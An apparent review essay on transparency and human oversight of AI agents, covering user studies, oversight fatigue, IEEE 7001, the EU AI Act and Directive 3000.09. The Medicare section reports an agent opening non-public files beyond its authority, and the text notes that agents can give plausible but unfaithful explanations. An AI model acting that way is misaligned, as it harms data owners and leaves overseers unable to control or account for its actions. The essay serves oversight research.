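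Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the agent had completed them correctly. In some sessions they had only a chat window, with a list of completed steps and the final output. In others they had the diagram as well. With it, they recalled 94 per cent of the agent's main steps instead of 78 per cent. They judged the outcome correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23 without it. The benefit depended on the kind of error:

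| The error | Correct judgements with chat only | Correct judgements with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The instructions sent two groups of articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out a list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews as if they were new | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

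The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the diagram's shape. Participants could see a missing branch for the non-fiction list, but they could not tell from the arrows that a town did not exist, just as the ship's display cannot reveal an undetected kayak. In two of the four cases, the agent had followed faulty instructions, so a good trace can also show an operator her own mistakes, which matters if she will have to answer for them.

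Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One saw three CVs go in and three entries come out, and assumed the work was done. Participants who compared different sources, such as the original instructions and the final spreadsheet, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose their own methods, so the more careful ones may have both compared more and judged better.

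A more serious limitation of the experiment is that every task participants reviewed contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Wu and colleagues therefore show that the diagram led people to reject more faulty work, but not whether it helped them tell faulty work from good work. In signal detection terms, the diagram may have changed their sensitivity, their bias or both.

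Developers who work on one project for months also need to understand how each change affects the rest of it. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues tested a live map of a software project. The map shows the project's parts by function, marks those the agent is working on, and keeps the changed parts highlighted until the next request. Eight developers used it for three successive tasks, while eight others had only the chat.

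Both groups completed every task and scored about the same on a test of their understanding of the features they had added, with medians of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16. The developers with the map seemed to know more about how the parts fitted together and less about exactly where the code was, but both differences are uncertain because so few people took part. The developers with the map also kept a steady pace, while those without it took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first. The map may have helped developers carry their understanding from one task to the next.

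Participants with the map trusted the agent slightly less. That could be an improvement if they had been trusting it too much, but the experiment contained no planted defects, so it cannot show whether they supervised the agent better. All eight admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them, and most apparently did so because the tests had passed.

Another remedy is to show the user where the agent is likely to be wrong. Chou and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on tools that suggest code. Highlighting the parts that would probably need editing helped programmers make faster, more targeted corrections, but highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned a low probability did not. A useful cue therefore has to predict where corrections are needed, and a model's own uncertainty may be a poor guide to that.

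An agent that does many kinds of tasks would need such cues for each one. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed built up this knowledge through experience, and one described having a sense of what the agent nearly always got right. A new user lacks that experience, and Lee's performance criterion would require the provider to supply the knowledge, for example by stating how often the agent finds the correct price when a website offers several.

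The timing of checks is also a compromise. According to Wu and colleagues, research by Zhou and colleagues found that asking users to confirm too often interrupts the work and takes effort on their part. If the agent asks only at the end, errors can build up and become harder to undo. The best time for a check is therefore probably just before a step that is hard to reverse, such as a payment or a deletion.

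### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Better displays may not be enough if supervising agents makes people worse at it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues. An agent produces more than its user can read and repeatedly asks for her approval, so she begins to approve without looking closely. She also does less of the work, so her skills fade, as Bainbridge warned would happen to process plant operators.

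They add that the effect could reinforce itself, because developers use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This would make careful supervision even harder, though nobody intended it.

The user studies support the first part of the argument, since participants accepted plausible work and developers skimmed. The evidence for a loss of skill is more indirect, coming largely from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a language model. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty". None of the experiments on agents described here lasted long enough to measure such a decline. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* became better at finding defects over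 a single session, although they had the benefit of seeing their results. Mitchell and colleagues' prediction about the effect on training is plausible, but they do not claim to have demonstrated it.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better displays would help, but argue that they would not be enough. Explanations can increase unjustified trust, and they only work if the supervisor pays attention, which long use of agents makes harder. No display can shorten a shift or give a supervisor expertise she lacks. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose changing the job as well as the software. An organisation could have supervisors regularly do the work without AI, rotate them between tasks, and prevent them from approving work when they would benefit from its approval. The software could ask a supervisor to record her own view before it shows her the agent's.

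Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations plant known errors, called canaries, in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. This would also give supervisors the feedback that seems to have helped in the programming experiment. A supervisor who misses several canaries may need a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against them.

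The opposing view is that people should check less, but choose better what to check. Reading everything would cancel the benefit of delegating, and Dissanayake and colleagues define effective oversight partly as recognising when a closer look is needed. A simple calculation shows when skipping a check is reasonable. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has made a serious error, *d* the chance that a check would find it, *L* the time lost if nobody does, and *C* the time the check takes. Checking saves time on average if

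*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in one task out of 50, and each undetected error wastes ten hours. A general check takes five minutes and finds 40 per cent of errors. It saves 0.02 × 0.4 × 600 = 4.8 minutes on average, slightly less than the time it takes, so the user would be right to skip it. If a more targeted check found 80 per cent of errors in the same five minutes, it would save 9.6 minutes and be worth doing. If the agent made serious errors in one out of ten tasks of this kind, even the general check would save 24 minutes.

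Mitchell and colleagues accept this kind of selective checking. They want organisations to reserve human approval for decisions that need judgement, let users review related actions together, and use automatic checks for properties that need no judgement. Their proposal differs from the developers' practice mainly in who chooses what to check. A user who decides in the moment is likely to rely on whether the work looks plausible or the tests passed, but silent defects look plausible and pass the tests. If someone sets the rules beforehand, based on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily it could be reversed, a tired user has less opportunity to relax them.

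Any such scheme also needs some random checks, because a user who examines only suspicious work never learns how often the rest is wrong and so cannot estimate *p*. Setting the rules in advance also helps a user who must account for the result. If an error gets through, she can use the rules to explain why she did not check that piece of work, which is a better explanation than saying it looked fine.

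### Files on a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August, so for about two months it could not have accounted for the access.

Most of the transparency criteria would have helped little by themselves. An agent can pursue a legitimate goal by opening a file it has no right to open, so its displayed goal might have looked normal. In stating its reason, the agent would probably have explained why the file was useful, but not whether it was allowed to read it. It might have forecast that the file would contain the information it needed. The agent's actions are more revealing because its trace can include the address of each file it opens, but most readers would not recognize from the address that a file is non-public.

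The missing information concerns the limits of the agent's authority, which the main sets of criteria cover poorly. Someone had to know both that the agent had opened the file and that the file was off limits. Different people were in a position to learn each of these facts:

| Who | What could have shown the access | What they would also have needed |
|---|---|---|
| The person supervising the agent's task | The addresses in the agent's trace | A list of what the agent was allowed to open, and a reason to read the trace |
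| The company's security staff | An automatic comparison of each trace with the agent's limits | Limits precise enough to separate public from non-public files on one site |
| The portal's administrators | The portal's own record of requests for files | A sign that the visitor was an AI agent, and someone to contact |

The person supervising the task could have found the agent's access to non-public addresses on the same day, but the studies of users suggest that this was unlikely. Even careful reviewers tend to check whether an answer is correct, not how the agent obtained it, so they would probably miss the access if the final answer looked right. An ordinary user would also have had little chance of recognising which addresses were non-public, and it would be unfair to hold her accountable for missing them.

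An automatic check run by the company would have been a better safeguard, because comparing an address with a list requires no judgement. It could have stopped the agent before it opened the file, or alerted someone within minutes. But a list of permitted websites might have included the portal if the agent had a good reason to visit its public pages, and the check would then have allowed this access. An agent also cannot assume that it is allowed to open a file because it is able to, since a website may fail to lock a file its owner never meant to publish. A cautious rule would require the agent to stop and ask whenever it reached anything the site's public pages did not link to.

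The portal's administrators were best placed to know which files were non-public, and they could have set an alarm on a decoy file that no legitimate visitor would open. But they could not easily tell from a request whether an agent had sent it, or whose agent it was. If agents had identified themselves to the sites they visited, with the name of the responsible company and an address for reports, an administrator who noticed a strange request in June could have told the company that day.

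## Standards and laws that make transparency checkable

Websites can rely on AI agents to identify themselves only if someone requires it and someone else checks, and the same holds for every transparency criterion. "The operator must be able to understand why the ship turned" is a reasonable demand, but two assessors could disagree about whether the same display meets it. To make it checkable, somebody has to specify who the information is for, what must be present and what evidence will count. One version might read: "Within five seconds of any change of course, the display names the vessel or hazard that caused it and gives its distance." An assessor could run twenty encounters in a simulator and check the display in each one.

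The rewording has a drawback, because it shifts the demand from what the operator understands to what is on her screen. A voluntary engineering standard, a European law and an American military directive each handle this problem differently.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001-2021 is the engineering association IEEE's standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, from robots to chatbots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that preceded it. The paper defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder from the system or its designers, so a printed manual can count. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form that is meaningful to the recipient.

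The standard names five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The shore operator is a user, and the maritime authority would send an investigator. Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most designers could achieve). According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published version keeps the five groups and the five levels for each.

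Each level describes a property, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has it. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed system already offered or could easily add. They wanted the higher levels to stretch designers, and some required techniques that were still the subject of research in 2021. Winfield and colleagues give these abbreviated levels for robots:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
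|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
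| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Unlike the levels for investigators, the levels for users do not build on one another, so a designer may supply the level 2 simulation without the level 1 manual.

For a user, the manual covers the system's purpose and general behaviour. Level 3 covers its reasoning, but only after it has acted. Level 4 covers expected behaviour, so the shore operator could ask before the voyage what the ship would do about a kayak in heavy rain. None of these levels requires a continuous display of the current goal and state, the most basic item in the SAT model, so a ship could meet them all while showing its operator only a green light during a turn.

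The investigators' levels are closer to what an inquiry needs. At level 4, the ship's log would record that the system gave way to a ferry and that a minimum speed ruled out slowing down. But none of the levels includes the operator's screen, so investigators could learn why the system turned without learning what she could have known about it.

An agent built on a language model can always produce an answer to "why did you just do that?", so it has the function that Level 3 for users requires. If the answer is plausible but unfaithful, however, it fails the standard's definition, which requires honest information about causes. The assessor would discover this only by running tests, such as planting a cue, and the abbreviated level does not require any.

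### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Designers and assessors can use the standard to rate an existing system (a System Transparency Assessment) or to set, before a system is built, the transparency levels it must reach (a System Transparency Specification).

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the transparency assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, holds conversations and crawls. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for them, that parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might break in. The bear kept no log, so almost nobody could have investigated an accident. The risk assessment therefore recommended a data recorder, and the transparency assessment assumes that the designers added one.

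| Group | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that explains the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, with descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it |
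| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult |

The result is a profile with no overall score. Winfield and colleagues warn that simply saying a system complies would be misleading, because a system needs only level 1 for a single group to comply. Without its recorder, RoboTED would score 0 for investigators and still comply, as would a cargo ship that came with only a manual.

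An assessor can inspect every item of evidence in the table, so the ratings are easy to reproduce. But the bear earns level 1 for users partly because its manual warns parents against trusting it too much, and it would earn the same level even if no parent read the manual.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with an imaginary company, nextVac, that wants to build a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. Its staff visit such places, choose a transparency level for each group, and write down why they chose it and left out the higher levels. Users need no "why" or "what if" function, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators get the robot's high-level decisions but not the reasons for them, because the robot does not learn. The company then assesses the design's ethical risks and revises the design until it is feasible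 and deals with those risks.

The standard does not set a sufficient level for each kind of system, so much depends on this written justification. For the cargo ship, nextVac's reasoning leads to the opposite result. The ship chooses among many manoeuvres and trades clearance against time and fuel, so its owner would struggle to explain why the operator could not ask about a turn or why the log recorded no reasons.

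### The EU AI Act

Unlike a voluntary standard, which a shipowner can ignore, the European Union's AI Act is law. Most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in a listed area such as education or employment. Software that rates job applicants, like the program in Loi and Spielkamp's example, is high-risk because of its use in employment. The Act applies less directly to the ship's collision-avoidance system, because it leaves marine equipment to existing safety legislation and requires the European Commission to take the AI requirements into account under that legislation.

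Four articles matter most to the person supervising a high-risk system.

**Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system operates. They cover the system's past states and actions, but the article does not list reasons as something to record, so a log might show that an applicant came ninth without showing why. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match.

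Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret and properly use its output. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and known circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks. These requirements are close to what Lee calls purpose and performance. The requirement on reasoning is weaker, because the instructions must describe any ability to explain outputs only "where applicable". For expected outcomes, the article requires general accuracy but no forecast for the individual case.

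**Article 14** requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely on automation too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article covers current state most directly, partly covers reasoning by requiring that overseers can interpret the output, and adds directability.

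**Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The article adds no information about goals or reasons, but it addresses the organisation's failure in Loi and Spielkamp's case. An employer who gave the rating software to an untrained, overworked employee would probably breach it. Six months is a short minimum for accountability, because a rejected applicant who complains after a year may find the log gone, unless another law requires the employer to keep it longer.

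None of the four articles requires the system to show its current goal or the predicted result of its next action. This omission matters little for software that only produces a ranking for someone to use, but it is important for a system that acts before its supervisor has read anything.

The four articles are not yet enforceable. The EU had planned to apply them from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains all four articles: 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, including employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in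 regulated products.

The delay also gives the European standards committee more time. Technical standards are supposed to define "sufficiently transparent" and "effectively overseen" in enough detail for an assessor to check them, which is not yet possible. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) described these standards in July as still to come. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the matching requirement. Until then, a company preparing for Article 14 must work from the law's general wording. One duty towards operators already applies. Data Protection Report explains that providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems on their behalf.

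Most users of AI agents will get little from the four articles even after 2027. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. All four duties may therefore not apply to an agent that writes code or plans a museum visit. The Act places further obligations on companies that make general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them detailed guidance, but that guidance does not specify what the person supervising a task should see.

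Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because developers intend agents to run largely without people. They say the approach assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. With an agent, one company may supply the model, another the software around it and a third the task, and each lacks information the others have.

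### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the operator's interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

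These clauses cover current state, the division of work and directability. They cover expected outcomes only partly, because the operator learns what the system will do but the clauses don't mention likely results or uncertainty. A neighbouring clause covers reasoning, requiring technologies and data sources to be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel". Those personnel could be engineers, so the clause could be met even if the operator did not understand the system's reasoning.

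The directive treats goals as limits on behaviour. A weapon must complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. This resembles Miller's rule that a subordinate must comply with an instruction or report that it cannot.

The present wording is stricter than the original. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "traceable" feedback on status but did not mention showing who performs which action. The 2023 version also added the clause about auditable and explainable technology. Scharre (2023), a defence analyst who annotated the text, links this clause to the spread of deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain.

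The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No updated text appears to be public as of early October 2026, so the January 2023 version is presumably still in force.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. Some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks are exempt, though in these cases the operator has the least time to understand what is happening. The approvals add scrutiny, but the directive's interface clauses set no threshold for "readily understandable". It leaves such details to testing and makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing concrete, testable requirements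 for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI.

The directive's scope is also disputed. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS argues that people still picture a drone or missile when they read this, although software that assigns targets to many drones can also meet the definition. If officials interpret the definition that narrowly, the interface rules may cover the drone's controls but not the screen on which someone supervises the choice of targets.

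| | IEEE 7001 | AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 and 26 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Voluntary | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | US military policy, with an update due |
| Covers | All autonomous systems | High-risk AI systems | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Goals | General behaviour, in a manual | Intended purpose, in the instructions | Limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions |
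| State | No separate level for users; logs for investigators | Monitoring during use, and logs | Feedback on system status |
| Reasoning | "Why" function for users; reasons logged for investigators at level 4 | Help with interpreting outputs; explanations where applicable | Technology explainable by relevant personnel |
| Expected outcomes | "What if" function | Expected accuracy and known risks | Actions the system will perform |
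| What an assessor examines | Whether each feature or document is present | Design, instructions and the deployer's arrangements; detailed standards still to come | Test results and, for most autonomous weapons, senior review |

### Conformity without understanding

An objection to all of these requirements is that conformity shows what a system discloses but not whether its operator understands it. Suppose two automated ships each have a function that explains their last action to the operator. One gives the explanation in a line, and the other gives a page that is too long to read before an approaching ferry arrives. An assessor who checks only whether the function exists must give both ships the same mark.

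In experiments with operators, displays that could pass such an inspection often failed to help people reject bad advice. Winfield and colleagues list over-confidence among the draft's unresolved problems. They also report a debate about whether a standard should require explanations at all, because an explanation is the system's interpretation of events and may contain errors that a plain log would not.

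An inspection can also undervalue a good system. A ship that manoeuvres predictably may be easy to supervise without a "why" function, but on this scale it would rank below an unpredictable ship that has one.

The standard can be defended because an operator can hardly understand information that nobody supplied, and checking for missing information takes little effort. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessments are especially worthwhile when they expose gaps in systems that learn. The objection is also weaker for accident investigators, who are experts with time to study a log, so having one already gives them much of what they need. The log's existence guarantees very little for an operator on watch, and the shipowner might even use the certificate as the kind of cover Green warns about.

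Regulators could answer the objection by requiring tests on representative operators. Some existing wording already suggests such tests, because documents alone cannot establish that an interface is "readily understandable to trained operators", or that a person can correctly interpret an output, as Article 14 requires. A requirement for the ship might read: "Operators with the usual training and workload stop at least 90 per cent of dangerous manoeuvres in time." An assessor can determine whether this requirement is met using existing experimental methods.

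The number of trials depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the regulator wants to be wrong no more than 5 per cent of the time when it passes a display whose operators catch only 90 per cent of dangerous manoeuvres. If operators catch every one in *n* independent trials, *n* must be large enough that

0.9<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

which gives 29 trials. If the regulator allows one miss, it needs 46. For a required rate of 99 per cent, it needs 299 trials without a single miss.

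The trials also have to be independent, which they won't be if one operator faces 29 dangerous manoeuvres in a day and soon expects the next one. It would be better to test many operators, giving each one or two failures among a long series of correct turns. The regulator would also have to count the correct turns they cancelled, or an operator who stopped the ship every time would pass. Testing this way costs far more than reading a manual, which is a reason to reserve it for systems that can do serious harm.

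An assurance case would let a regulator use both kinds of evidence. Safety engineers use this method to argue that a system is acceptable in a particular setting, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain. The argument starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Britain's offshore industry adopted such cases after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. For the ship, the main claim might be that the operator can stop a dangerous turn in time, supported by three others:

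- The display gives her the information she needs. An inspection against IEEE 7001 could support part of this.
- She understands it in the time available, as trials with operators would show.
- Her order reaches the helm, which engineers can test by interrupting the satellite link.

Because the argument is written down, a critic can accept the first claim and challenge the second. A critic has much less to dispute in a certificate that records only a level.

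Trials on operators are also limited, because their results hold only for the system and setting tested. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A trial of its supervisors at Anthropic might have been a poor guide to how they would cope at the newspaper. A general-purpose agent has so many tasks and users that its provider can test only a sample of them.

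The cargo ship has one job and a known group of operators, so representative trials are more realistic for it. The trials would still need repeating after a major software update or a move to a busier coast. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires officials to monitor whether changes to a weapon's design or operating environment call for more testing.
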